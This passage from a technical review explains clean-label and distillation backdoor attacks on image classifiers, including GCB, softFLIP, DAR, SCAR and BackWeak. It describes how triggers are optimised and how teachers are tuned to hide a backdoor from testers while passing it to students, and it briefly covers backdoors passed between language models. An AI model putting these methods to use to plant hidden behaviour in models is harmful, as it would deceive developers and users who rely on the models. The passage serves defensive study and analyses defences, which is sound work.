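In November 2025, Xu, Yang and colleagues proposed a way around this trade-off in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. Their attack, Generative Adversarial Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB), searches for a feature so easy to learn that very few wrong labels are enough. The feature has to meet three requirements:

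- **Existence.** Some of the clean training images must already have it, because the attacker can't add it to them.
- **Separability.** A network must easily tell images with the feature from images without it. This is what keeps the number of wrong labels low.
- **Irrelevancy.** The feature must have little to do with the true class. If the feature were "has wheels", the wrong labels would damage what the classifier knows about trucks and cars.

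The attacker trains three networks together on the clean images. The generator G takes an image x, its true class y and a switch c that is either 0 or 1, and produces a new version of the image. A discriminator compares these versions with real images of the same class, and the generator learns to make them hard to tell apart. This helps meet the existence requirement, since the discriminator could use a feature that never occurs in real images to detect the generated ones.

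The recognition network Q looks at a generated image and guesses whether the switch was 0 or 1. Its loss is

recognition loss = −average of log Q(c | G(x, c, y), y)

The loss is 0.69 if Q gives the correct setting a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if Q gives it 0.9. Training adjusts both networks to lower this loss, so the generator learns to make two versions of each image that Q can tell apart. To meet the third requirement, the attacker sets the switch at random, independently of the class, and gives the true class to all three networks. This encourages the generator to indicate the switch's setting through variation within a class, such as the colour of the background.

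After training, the attacker runs Q on the real images and gives each one a score:

score = Q(c = 1 | x, y) − Q(c = 0 | x, y)

The attacker then relabels the highest-scoring images from other classes as the target class. To attack the trained classifier, the attacker runs a new image through the generator with the switch set to 1. Training the networks takes at most two hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

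Unlike in FLIP, the attacker doesn't choose the trigger. On most datasets the generator produced colour changes, and on MNIST it changed the thickness of the digits. In one CIFAR-10 run with a different learning rate, the trigger was a frame around the picture.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack with parts of the method removed. At a 1% poison rate on CIFAR-10, the full attack had a 100% success rate. Without the discriminator, success fell to 8.97%, probably because the generator learned to produce patterns that fooled Q but had no effect on other networks. When the attacker dropped the recognition loss and relabelled the darkest images instead, success was 42.9%.

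Removing the true class barely reduced attack success, which stayed at 98.9%, but it badly damaged the pictures. New classifiers trained and tested on the triggered pictures with their correct labels reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the full method and 93.9% on untouched images. The 91.2% accuracy suggests that a truck triggered by the full method still looks like a truck, but this is not conclusive, because the generator is given the true class and could leave traces of it that a classifier can detect.

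### A lower bound on attack success

Xu and colleagues prove that

attack success ≥ 1 − δ − ε

Here δ is the classifier's error, the share of images like the relabelled ones that it does not assign to the target class. The mismatch ε is the total variation distance between the triggered images and the relabelled ones. This is the largest gap, over all sets of images, between the share of triggered images and the share of relabelled images that fall in the set.

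Suppose the classifier assigns 96% of images like the relabelled ones to the target class, so δ is 0.04, and the mismatch ε is 0.10. The share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class can be at most 10 points lower, so the attack succeeds at least 86% of the time.

The proof holds for any classifier, however the attacker trained the generator. However, it doesn't show that δ and ε are small in practice, and it doesn't cover clean accuracy. It also seems to explain little of GCB's success. On CIFAR-10, triggered test images fooled the classifier nearly every time after four passes through the data, while the classifier was still slow to learn the relabelled training images. Xu and colleagues suggest that the relabelled images show the feature weakly and the generated ones show it strongly. If so, the two groups don't match well, ε may be large, and the guarantee may be weak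 even though the attack works.

### Results on six datasets and other tasks

In these tests, the attacker tries to make the classifier assign images from every other class to the target class. The poison rate is the share of images outside the target class that have a wrong label. CIFAR-10 has 45,000 training images outside the target class, so a rate of 0.5% means 225 wrong labels. At that rate, Xu and colleagues report an attack success of 97.9%, while clean accuracy falls by less than 1%. Another table in the paper gives 100% for the same rate, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

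The next table uses the paper's default classifier, a PreActResNet-18. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, 1% poison rate | Attack success, 1% | Attack success, 0.5% | Attack success, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 100% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 100% | 97.9% or 100% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 96.7% | 92.1% | 45.9% |
| GTSRB | 95.9% | 96.0% | – | – |

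On CIFAR-10, 45 wrong labels are enough for a 98.5% attack success rate. About the same number on CIFAR-100 gives less than half that rate. The other two datasets were Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. The paper reports that GCB could reach at least 90% attack success on all six datasets while losing no more than 1% in clean accuracy.

GCB also needs fewer of the owner's images than FLIP. With access to a random tenth of the images, GCB still reached 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, while FLIP reached 20.4% and 1.3%. A single annotator who labels a tenth of a dataset could therefore be a threat, at least if nobody else labels the same images.

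GCB is weaker on multi-label images. Xu and colleagues compared it with the attack by Chen and colleagues on two versions of Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes, at a 5% poison rate. GCB succeeded 67.5% and 70.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% and 85.2% for the older attack. But GCB left average precision on the source class above 93%, while the older attack cut it to about 74%, a drop that an owner could notice by checking each class separately.

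GCB also works on tasks where the answer isn't a class. In a regression test, the model predicted a picture's hue, saturation and brightness as numbers. In the AAAI conference version of the paper, changing 1% of the labels reduced the error between the model's output on triggered pictures and the attacker's chosen output from 0.296 to 0.029. The error on ordinary pictures rose only from 0.0128 to 0.0141. In semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, the error relative to the attacker's chosen output fell from 1.207 to 0.303, and the ordinary error rose from 0.211 to 0.214. The attacker's control was much less exact in segmentation, but the backdoor was just as hard to notice.

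### What the attacker must do at test time

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker must run each image through the generator, which redraws the whole image. The attacker therefore needs to submit an image file or tamper with one before it reaches the classifier. None of the experiments put the trigger on a physical object.

The generator also needs the picture's true class, which Xu and colleagues supplied in every test. This is easy for someone uploading a photograph they know shows a truck, but an attacker automatically altering unknown pictures would have to guess each class first. The paper doesn't test how much the attack would weaken if some guesses were wrong.

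### Nine defences, and some that worked better

Xu and colleagues tested GCB on CIFAR-10 against nine recent defences that do not need a separate set of clean data. Six of them left attack success at 100%. One of the six, ABL, looks for training examples that the network learns unusually fast, but the network learns GCB's relabelled images slowly. PIPD reduced attack success to 87.7%, and ReBack reduced it to 71.6%.

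Of the nine defences, only MSPC, which flags images whose predicted class stays the same when the pixel values are scaled up, worked reasonably well. It reduced attack success to 23.9% and left clean accuracy at 91.5%. FLIP did worse than GCB against all nine defences, with an average attack success of 53.2%, compared with 87.0% for GCB.

The results in the paper's appendix are more encouraging for defenders. With 2,500 correctly labelled images (5% of the training set), a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM reduced GCB's success rate to 1.8% and kept clean accuracy at 92.7%. Another method, SAU, reduced the success rate to 5.4%. A team that doubts its labels could have people it trusts label 2,500 images, which is far less work than checking all 50,000.

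Two defences also stopped GCB on CIFAR-100 without such a set. Both draw on information that the attacker's labels can't corrupt. DBD first trains the network on the images without labels. It reduced attack success to 1.3%, but clean accuracy was only 62.1%. CGD, developed by several of the same researchers, uses CLIP, a large pretrained network that matches images with text. It reduced attack success to 0.0%, with a clean accuracy of 68.6%.

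Methods for training on noisy labels did much worse. Xu and colleagues tried five, and GCB's success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at 100% with all of them. These methods usually rely on mistakes being random and therefore hard to learn, but GCB's wrong labels follow a simple rule.

CleanLab, a widely used tool for finding label errors, had the same difficulty. It uses confident learning, which flags a label when a model gives that label a low probability. In the test, the model was at least as confident about the relabelled images as about many correctly labelled ones, so CleanLab didn't separate them effectively. The AAAI version called label cleaning "an ineffective defense" on this evidence. A later revision limits the result to the model, data and CleanLab settings tested, and adds that other label-cleaning methods might still work. The narrower claim is the right one, because the paper tested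 only one tool and shows the distribution of confidence scores without giving a detection rate.

### The dispute over FLIP

Xu and colleagues argue that FLIP works only if the attacker knows the design of the owner's network, and that it reduces accuracy too much to stay hidden. Jha and colleagues report that their labels carry over well between network designs.

Results differ widely on how well FLIP's labels work across network designs. Xu and colleagues changed 3% of the labels and measured 86.3% attack success on a PreActResNet-18, which resembles the network they had used to make the labels. Success was 3.4% on a vision transformer, and they report that FLIP failed on every other design they tried, including an ordinary ResNet-18. Jha and colleagues, also changing 3% of the labels, had reached 98.0% on a ResNet-18 with labels made for a ResNet-32. Those labels reached 63.0% even on the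 very different VGG-19, not far below the 69.5% from labels made for a VGG-19.

The obvious difference between the tests is the number of source classes, but it can't fully explain the difference in results. Jha and colleagues tested transfer only with trucks as the source class, while Xu and colleagues attacked all nine classes other than the target. Attacking all nine is harder because the attacker has to spread the same number of wrong labels over more classes. However, when Jha and colleagues attacked all nine classes with the same design on both sides, success at 1,500 flips fell only from 99.8% to 95.6%.

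Each difficulty alone did limited damage in Xu and colleagues' tests, but they report no transfer test with a single source class, which would combine the two. The combination may do much more damage than either difficulty alone. The training set-ups also differed, as Xu and colleagues trained the victim for half as many passes, with a starting learning rate a tenth as large. Rerunning their transfer test with trucks as the only source class would show how much the number of source classes matters.

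The disagreement about accuracy is smaller than it looks. Jha and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 90.14% for FLIP with all nine source classes and 3% of labels changed, a loss of 2.2 points. Xu and colleagues measured 91.9% at the same rate. Their classifiers trained on correct labels scored 93.9% in a separate experiment, which suggests a loss of about 2 points. The loss of over 8 points that Xu and colleagues cite for older attacks is an average over six datasets, with 10% of the labels wrong.

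By the same rough comparison, GCB at a 1% poison rate loses about 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. Its advantage is clearer at 0.1%, where it loses 0.2 points on average and no class loses more than 0.5. FLIP with one source class concentrates its damage on that class, because most of its wrong labels fall there. In the truck attack that Dey and Islam examined, more than a quarter of the truck images had a wrong label.

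## Passing a backdoor to a student through clean images: softFLIP and DAR

FLIP and GCB target teams that train directly on labels from someone else. Other teams use clean images to distil a teacher model, and Pang and colleagues, among others, found that the student usually doesn't inherit an ordinary backdoor from the teacher. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher on triggered images with wrong labels, and the backdoor worked on 99.9% of triggered test images. After they distilled the teacher into a student on clean images, the backdoor worked on only 0.20% of triggered test images. The student's clean accuracy was 94.39%, slightly better than the teacher's 93.91%.

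*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on ImageNet with four standard backdoors: BadNets; Blend, which lays a faint pattern over the whole image; Refool, which adds a reflection; and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. The attack success rate was above 96% for every teacher and below 1% for every student. Five of the eight students scored about 0.1%, which is roughly how often a classifier that ignores the trigger would choose any one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

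### Why ordinary backdoors don't reach the student

The usual explanation, which Yoshida and Fujino also gave, is that the trigger never appears in the clean images, so the teacher's outputs on them don't show how it responds to the trigger. If a backdoored teacher and a clean one gave exactly the same outputs on all of those images, they would produce the same distillation loss and therefore the same student.

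Lee and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the networks' channels, the parts of each layer that respond to particular features of a picture. For each backdoor, they found the four channels that contributed most to the target class on triggered pictures, then measured how strongly those channels responded to 20,000 clean ImageNet pictures. With the four ordinary backdoors, the channels ranked between the 1st and the 21st percentile. They hardly responded to clean pictures, so training on those pictures would do little to make the student copy them.

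Research on language models suggests the same. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoors with rare trigger words had attack success rates below 6% in students, while triggers assembled from common words reached up to about 60%. But there are exceptions. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The teacher and student started from the same base model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a simpler trait, a preference for an animal, can pass between models that share neither starting weights nor architecture.

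The protection fails once an attacker alters the teacher's answers on clean images.

### softFLIP: wrong probabilities on clean images

In softFLIP, Jha and colleagues leave out FLIP's final rounding and mix each optimised soft label with the true one:

returned label = w × true label + (1 − w) × corrupted label

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the true label's share of the mixed label. Suppose the corrupted label for a truck is 0.70 deer, 0.20 truck and 0.10 car. With w at 0.8, the student receives 0.84 truck, 0.14 deer and 0.02 car.

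A higher w makes the labels more accurate and the backdoor weaker. The table gives averages over ten students trained on CIFAR-10. With correct labels, clean accuracy was 92.4% for the ResNet-32 in the sinusoidal test, 94.1% for the ResNet-18 and 92.5% for the ResNet-32 in the corner-patch test.

| Share of true label (w) | ResNet-32, sinusoidal: clean accuracy | Attack success | ResNet-18, sinusoidal: clean accuracy | Attack success | ResNet-32, corner patches: clean accuracy | Attack success |
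|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 100% | 93.0% | 98.7% | 88.1% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 90.5% | 99.9% | 93.3% | 95.6% | 89.0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 91.0% | 99.0% | 93.7% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 25.3% | 93.9% | 33.6% | 90.9% | 100% |

Whenever w is above 0.5, the true class has the highest probability in every label. At w = 0.8, a reviewer who compared each image with its label's most probable class would therefore find no mistakes, yet the sinusoidal trigger works 99% of the time on the ResNet-32. A probability of 0.14 for a wrong class isn't suspicious by itself, because unpoisoned soft labels also contain such values.

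Jha and colleagues describe softFLIP as stronger than FLIP, but the results depend on the trigger. With the sinusoidal trigger on the ResNet-18, softFLIP reached 95.6% attack success at 93.3% clean accuracy, while FLIP with 1,000 flipped labels reached 81.2% at 92.7%. FLIP did better with the corner patches. With 500 flipped labels, it reached 99.6% attack success at 91.6% clean accuracy, and that clean accuracy was higher than softFLIP's at any tested mixture. With the three-pixel trigger, softFLIP reached at most 44.5% attack success, even when no true labels were mixed in.

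### Can a published teacher return such labels?

softFLIP assumes that the attacker can return any list of probabilities for each of the owner's images. Someone who sells a file of soft labels has that control. So does someone who runs the teacher on their own server, because they can recognise a picture they have prepared for and send back a stored answer.

A published model gives its author much less control. The owner downloads the model and runs it on their own images, and it computes each answer from the pixels. The owner usually crops and flips the images at random during training, so the same image can produce a slightly different answer on every pass. To deliver softFLIP this way, the attacker would have to train a teacher that reproduces a particular corrupted label for each image. A large network might memorise such labels for images that the attacker has. It would have no labels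 to memorise for other images, and FLIP was already weak when the attacker had only a fifth of the owner's data.

Jha and colleagues didn't build a teacher of this kind. Their experiment proves that soft labels on clean images can carry a backdoor, but it doesn't show that a downloaded teacher would produce those labels. An attacker who publishes a model needs wrong answers that follow a rule, one that the teacher can learn and that also applies to pictures the attacker has never seen. (The attacker can also tune the teacher itself so that distillation passes the backdoor on, as Wang and Zhao do with BackWeak.)

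### Contrast as a rule

*INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses contrast as its trigger, measured as the variance of a picture's brightness, which is roughly the average squared difference between each pixel and the picture's mean. In the label-only version of the attack, the attacker gives the target label to the 1% of training images with the highest contrast. A model trained on these labels learns to assign high-contrast pictures to the target class. The attacker can then trigger the backdoor by raising a picture's contrast above the threshold.

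In this scenario, the owner trains the teacher on a large unverified dataset and then distils it on trusted images to filter out any backdoor. This worked against four other attacks, whose success rates in the students never exceeded 3.5%, but failed against INK. On CIFAR-10, INK's success rate was 99.7% in the teacher and between 99.0% and 99.8% in four students, including one with a different design and one distilled on a different dataset. On German traffic signs, it was 85.3% in one student and at least 99.9% in the other two.

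Some trusted photographs also have high contrast, and the teacher labels those wrongly. Liu and colleagues call the teacher a "poisoned labeler", which turns distillation into an ordinary label attack. They also give a proof that contrast has about the same distribution in different datasets, but the proof treats pixels as independent random numbers. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are usually similar, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

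An owner who suspects INK can leave out high-contrast pictures. Liu and colleagues expected this defence and suggested that attackers could use an image's frequencies, or a few pixels in chosen places, instead of its overall contrast. DAR uses both kinds of rule and finds them automatically.

### How DAR finds its rule

Lee and colleagues published DAR (Discover-and-Relabel) in October 2026. The attacker trains the teacher and controls its labels, but has no part in the distillation and doesn't choose the student's design. The attacker first searches for a small part of a picture that already looks much the same in many clean images.

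Write φ(x) for the part of image x that the attacker measures. In the spatial version, φ(x) is a fixed patch, such as the four-by-four block of pixels in the bottom right corner. The attacker takes this patch from each of 10,000 images and treats every patch as a candidate prototype. The attacker also chooses ρ, the share of images that should satisfy the rule. Then

radius of p = the distance from p within which a share ρ of the patches lie

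p\* = the candidate with the smallest radius

t = the radius of p\*

and an image satisfies the rule if

distance between φ(x) and p\* < t

Suppose the patch were a single pixel, and its brightness in ten images were 10, 40, 41, 43, 70, 90, 120, 150, 200 and 240. The attacker wants a rule that covers three of these images. A radius of 2 around 41 covers 40, 41 and 43, and every other candidate needs a larger radius to cover three. The attacker therefore chooses 41 as the prototype and sets the threshold just above 2.

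The attacker then gives the target label to every training image that satisfies the rule and trains the teacher. The teacher learns the ordinary classes and also learns to assign images with this kind of corner to the target class. Some of the clean images the owner uses for distillation also have this kind of corner. The teacher assigns them to the target class, and the student learns the rule from the teacher's outputs.

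To use the backdoor, the attacker pastes the prototype into the corner of a new picture. The distance is then 0, so the picture always satisfies the rule. In the real attack the prototype is probably a smooth patch with little detail, because smooth patches resemble each other most. This guess fits Lee and colleagues' finding that, with Gaussian blur, nearly 12% of images satisfied the spatial rule instead of about 5%.

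The frequency version works the same way but uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that form edges and texture. Here φ(x) is the set of numbers for the broadest waves, which describe the large areas of light and dark. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker replaces these numbers with the prototype's and converts the result back into a picture.

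The attacker needs only a few images for any of this, and they don't have to be the owner's. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, Lee and colleagues used fewer than 0.1% of the images to find a spatial rule meant to cover 5% of the dataset, and it covered 5.2%.

A company could also use DAR legitimately, by planting such a rule in its own model as a watermark. It could then send triggered pictures to a suspected product to find out whether someone had distilled the model without permission.

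### Results on ImageNet

Lee and colleagues relabelled 5% of the training images for spatial DAR and 3% for frequency DAR, or roughly 60,000 and 36,000 images. That many wrong labels would be hard to hide from an annotation team, but here the attacker trains the teacher, and nobody else needs to see the labels.

The first four columns of figures are for a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. The last is for a ResNet-18 teacher and a student with half as many channels.

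| Backdoor | Teacher's clean accuracy | Teacher's attack success | Student's clean accuracy | Student's attack success | Smaller student's attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.74% | – | 70.50% | – | – |
| BadNets | 76.46% | 99.11% | 70.97% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| Refool | 75.65% | 97.73% | 70.45% | 0.80% | 0.98% |
| WaNet | 76.19% | 99.98% | 70.75% | 0.09% | 0.58% |
| Blend | 75.98% | 99.89% | 70.37% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
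| Spatial DAR | 73.12% | 99.95% | 68.52% | 96.23% | 94.83% |
| Frequency DAR | 74.62% | 100% | 70.08% | 96.65% | 98.96% |

Lee and colleagues write that attack success stays above 96% in both pairs, but it is 94.83% for the smaller student with spatial DAR. The difference hardly matters, since ordinary backdoors almost disappear.

The triggers don't work merely because they happen to resemble the target class. In the test with 100 classes, frequency DAR reached about 97% in the student with each of three targets, and spatial DAR reached 79% to 86%.

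The attack can also work when the student's architecture is quite different from the teacher's. With a ResNet-50 teacher, attack success was between 84% and 90% in an EfficientNet, another convolutional network. In a small vision transformer, it was 88% with spatial DAR and 96% with frequency DAR, even though the training heavily mixed and recombined images.

The channel measurements agree with the explanation, though not perfectly. In the teacher, the four channels most important to spatial DAR ranked at the 79th percentile on clean images, far above those of any ordinary backdoor. The four most important to frequency DAR ranked only at the 28th percentile in the teacher, not much above Blend's 21st, but at the 71st in the student.

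### The cost in clean accuracy

DAR lowers the ResNet-50 teacher's clean accuracy by 3.6 points in the spatial version and 2.1 points in the frequency version. These losses are close to what the rule alone would cause. If 5% of test images satisfy the rule and the teacher assigns all of them to the target class, accuracy should fall by about 5% of 76.74, or 3.8 points. For a rule that covers 3% of images, the loss should be 2.3 points.

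In 10,000 test images spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, only 10 belong to the target class. By the same estimate, a teacher with spatial DAR would assign about 500 to it, and one with frequency DAR about 300. An owner who counted how often the teacher predicted each class should notice the excess. Lee and colleagues don't report such a count, so these figures are only estimates.

The students lose less, 2.0 points with spatial DAR and 0.4 with frequency DAR, probably because the correct labels also had some weight in their training. A loss of 0.4 points would be easy to miss. The attacker can also relabel fewer images. With a frequency rule covering 1% of the training set, a ResNet-18 teacher had a 99.68% attack success rate and a clean accuracy of 69.77%, compared with 69.76% without a backdoor. However, that test covered only the teacher, and a rarer rule gives the student fewer examples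 to learn from.

Repairing the teacher before distilling it does not reliably remove the backdoor. Lee and colleagues tried five repair methods on the ResNet-50, and frequency DAR kept at least 99.8% attack success after every one. Spatial DAR was easier to remove. A method called CLP, which cuts out channels that are unusually sensitive to changes in the input, reduced its attack success to zero. Lee and colleagues suggest that the frequency rule is harder to remove because the images that satisfy it are concentrated in certain classes, so suppressing the rule also damages features that the classifier needs for those classes.

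### Choosing images for distillation

Owners often distil a teacher on different images from those used to train it. Lee and colleagues kept the same backdoored teachers and changed only the distillation images.

| Distillation images | Attack success, spatial DAR | Attack success, frequency DAR |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic OpenGL images | 94.8% | 100% |
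| 50 ImageNet classes, including the target | 94.7% | 99.96% |
| 50 ImageNet classes, without the target | 0% | 0% |

Switching to another collection of photographs gave no protection, because the same corners and broad patterns of light occur there too. The synthetic images didn't help either, but that matters less in practice because students trained on them classified only about 15% of ordinary pictures correctly, too few for anyone to use them.

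Lee and colleagues explain the zeros in the last row by saying that without the target class, the distillation images no longer support the rule. This is hard to reconcile with how DAR works, because images of any class can satisfy the rule, and the teacher should assign them to the target class whether or not real examples of that class are present. A simpler explanation is that a student built for those 50 classes could not output any other class, so its attack success would be zero whatever it had learned. The zeros would then not be evidence that leaving out the target class is a defence. Testing a student that could still output the target class would show which explanation is right.

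Under either explanation, leaving out the target class is rarely practical, because the owner doesn't know which class the attacker chose and a student usually needs examples of every class it has to recognise. The result is more useful to a team that needs only 50 of a teacher's 1,000 classes. That team is safe from this backdoor if the target is not among the 50, but it can't know that in advance.

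Real photographs from the teacher's own task blocked ordinary backdoors, but substitute images in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* let several through. Two of the three methods in that paper generate images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ as much as possible. Their outputs differ strongly on a triggered picture if the student lacks the backdoor, so the search can produce something like the trigger. The third method cuts patches from a single large photograph without using the teacher, yet it transferred one noise-like trigger with 100% success. The paper suggests that random changes to the patches may have produced something similar to that trigger.

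Real images from the task are therefore the better choice against ordinary backdoors, but they don't stop DAR. Removing the pictures that satisfy DAR's rule would work only if the owner knew the rule. Poor picture quality can also cause more pictures to satisfy it. In a standard set of artificially damaged ImageNet pictures, Lee and colleagues found that 32% of those with added fog satisfied the frequency rule, compared with the 3% the attacker had aimed for.

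An owner who has trustworthy labels for the distillation images can give them more weight in the student's loss. In the main tests, the teacher's answers had a weight of 0.7 and the correct labels 0.3. When Lee and colleagues gave both a weight of 0.5, spatial DAR fell from 94.8% to 52.5% in the smaller student, but frequency DAR fell only from 99.0% to 94.8%. They didn't test teacher weights below 0.5.

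## Downloaded teachers altered to pass on hidden behaviour: ADBA, SCAR and BackWeak

With DAR, the attacker looks for a pattern that clean photographs already contain. An attacker who trains the teacher can instead change how it learns a trigger, so that distillation passes the backdoor to the student. For example, a team might download such a teacher from a public repository and distil it on its own carefully checked photographs. As with DAR, the attacker does not control the distillation.

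In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024), researchers uploaded a backdoored teacher to Hugging Face, downloaded it from a separate account and distilled it into a student, which inherited the backdoor.

### ADBA: rehearsing with a stand-in student

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed the first attack designed to pass a backdoor from a teacher to its student in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, or ADBA. The attacker trains a stand-in student alongside the teacher, distilling from it as a real student would, to see how much of the backdoor gets through. The attacker also adjusts the trigger's pixels during training instead of fixing them in advance.

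Attack success averaged 95.92% on MNIST, 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on German traffic signs across students of several designs. When Ge and colleagues varied the distillation settings, the averages were still 91.72% on MNIST and 92.37% on CIFAR-10. However, the trigger also works on the teacher, so a team that tests the teacher could find it.

### SCAR: a teacher that ignores its own trigger

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, removed this weakness. Their attack, SCAR, produces a teacher that classifies triggered pictures correctly, although its students do not. The attacker again uses a stand-in student and trains the teacher to minimise the sum of four losses:

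- the teacher's loss on clean pictures with their true labels
- the teacher's loss on triggered pictures with their true labels
- the stand-in's loss on clean pictures with their true labels
- the stand-in's loss on triggered pictures with the target label

The last two depend on the teacher only through distillation, so the attacker has to know how a small change in the teacher's weights would change the distilled student. This is a two-level problem like the one FLIP avoids, and SCAR tackles it directly with implicit differentiation.

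Write λ for the teacher's weights and ω for the weights of the fully trained stand-in. When distillation has finished, the slope of the distillation loss with respect to ω is zero. If the teacher changes slightly, ω must move so that the slope is zero again, which gives

change in ω per unit change in λ = −H⁻¹ × M

Here H holds the second derivatives of the distillation loss with respect to ω, and M holds the mixed ones with respect to ω and λ. Suppose, for example, that the teacher has a single weight λ, the student has a single weight ω, and the distillation loss is ½(ω − λ)² + ½(ω − 1)². The first term pulls the student towards the teacher and the second pulls it towards the true labels. H is 2 and M is −1, so the formula gives ½, which means that moving the teacher's weight by 1 moves the trained student's weight by ½.

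Real networks have too many weights to compute H⁻¹ exactly. Chen and colleagues distil the stand-in for 20 steps, approximate the formula with 100 rounds of a simpler calculation, update the teacher, and repeat the cycle 200 times. On one consumer graphics card, this took about 21 hours for CIFAR-10 and 59 hours for 50 classes of ImageNet.

Before any of this, the attacker designs the trigger, a pattern they add to the whole picture. They take a clean teacher and a clean student distilled from it, and adjust the pattern until both assign triggered pictures to the target class.

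The table gives results for a ResNet-50 teacher and three students of different designs, distilled on clean pictures by matching the teacher's outputs.

| Model | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, 50 ImageNet classes | Attack success, 50 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (ResNet-50) | 92.47% | 1.50% | 64.28% | 2.12% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 91.62% | 99.94% | 63.80% | 81.69% |
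| ShuffleNet-V2 | 89.15% | 99.02% | 63.12% | 72.86% |
| EfficientViT | 86.82% | 86.31% | 60.00% | 53.55% |

The attack also worked with two other kinds of distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's intermediate features or the relations between the teacher's answers to different pictures. The lowest success rate was 77.28% on CIFAR-10 and 52.98% on ImageNet. The attack lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 points on ImageNet. A team that knows what a ResNet-50 normally scores on ImageNet might become suspicious of the drop there.

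A teacher altered with SCAR can pass the tests that teams are often advised to run before using a downloaded teacher. Even a tester who had the exact trigger would clear the CIFAR-10 teacher, because the trigger works on it only 1.50% of the time. Chen and colleagues also report that seven automatic detection methods failed, although a few of these failures were alarms that named the wrong target class, which might still have led a cautious repository to reject the model. They conclude that developers should always test the student, even if the teacher has passed.

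Repairing the teacher before distillation did not help either. When Chen and colleagues applied Neural Attention Distillation and a pruning method to a SCAR teacher, attack success in the student stayed between 89.20% and 99.94%.

### BackWeak: gentle fine-tuning

In November 2025, Wang and Zhao showed with BackWeak that an attacker needs neither a stand-in student nor a two-level calculation. The attacker starts with a normally trained teacher and designs a "weak trigger", a faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker adjusts the trigger to make the target class more probable on triggered pictures, but stops strengthening it whenever the trigger alone fools the clean teacher on 5% of them.

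The attacker then adds the trigger to 30% of the training pictures, gives them the target label, and fine-tunes the teacher with a learning rate (step size) of 0.0001, a hundredth of the original. They freeze the last layer, so the backdoor has to go into the features the network computes from a picture. They also flip and shift the trigger at random to keep the teacher from memorising one exact pattern.

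The small steps are essential. The next table shows Wang and Zhao's results on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-34 teacher and a MobileNet-V2 student, when they changed only the fine-tuning learning rate.

| Fine-tuning rate | Teacher's clean accuracy | Teacher's attack success | Student's attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.17% | 100% | 3.64% |
| 0.001 | 89.52% | 100% | 33.52% |
| 0.0001 | 87.17% | 99.87% | 97.43% |

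Wang and Zhao suggest that with large steps, the teacher learns the trigger as an isolated exception, so its answers on clean pictures hardly change. With small steps, it has to fit the trigger into the features it already uses for ordinary classes. This slightly shifts its outputs on clean pictures, and the student copies the shift. The explanation is a supposition, but it fits the finding that teachers that passed on more of the backdoor also made more mistakes on clean pictures.

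The effects of the distillation settings support the same conclusion. Wang and Zhao measured an attack success of 97.43% with the weight of the teacher's outputs, α, at 0.5 and the temperature, T, at 5. Success fell to 18.51% when they lowered only α, to 0.1, and to 21.09% when they lowered only T, to 1. The backdoor apparently passes to the student through the small probabilities that a higher temperature increases. As with DAR, giving trustworthy labels more weight weakens the attack. Here it did not reduce the student's clean accuracy, which was 90.11% at α = 0.1 and 89.75% at α = 0.5.

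Wang and Zhao split each training set in half so that the attacker and the owner had no images in common. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.1% to 99.2% of the time across three student designs when the students were trained to match the teacher's outputs. Success rates were mostly similar with the other two kinds of distillation, but one ShuffleNet-V2 reached only 60.8%. On 50 ImageNet classes, they ranged from 69.7% to 98.5%.

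Both teams also distilled on CINIC-10, a different dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. SCAR's success rate in a MobileNet-V2 fell to between 54.8% and 75.6%. BackWeak's did not fall, and with relation-based distillation it rose from 98.53% to 99.57%. The change of images was fairly mild, because CINIC-10 mixes CIFAR-10's images with shrunken ones from ImageNet. But it still lowered the teachers' accuracy on the new test images to 68.8% for SCAR and 64.6% for BackWeak, so few teams would distil this way.

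Unlike SCAR, BackWeak does not survive repair. After the teacher was repaired with Neural Attention Distillation, attack success in the MobileNet-V2 student distilled from it was 3.34%, about the same as in a student with no backdoor. The repair cut the teacher's clean accuracy from 87.97% to 70.67%, though the student still reached 85.73%.

### Does the trigger fool a clean model anyway?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a normally trained network misclassify almost any picture it is added to. The same pattern often works on several network designs. If an attacker uses such a pattern as the trigger, the attack success rate in the student will be high whether or not the teacher passed on the hidden behaviour.

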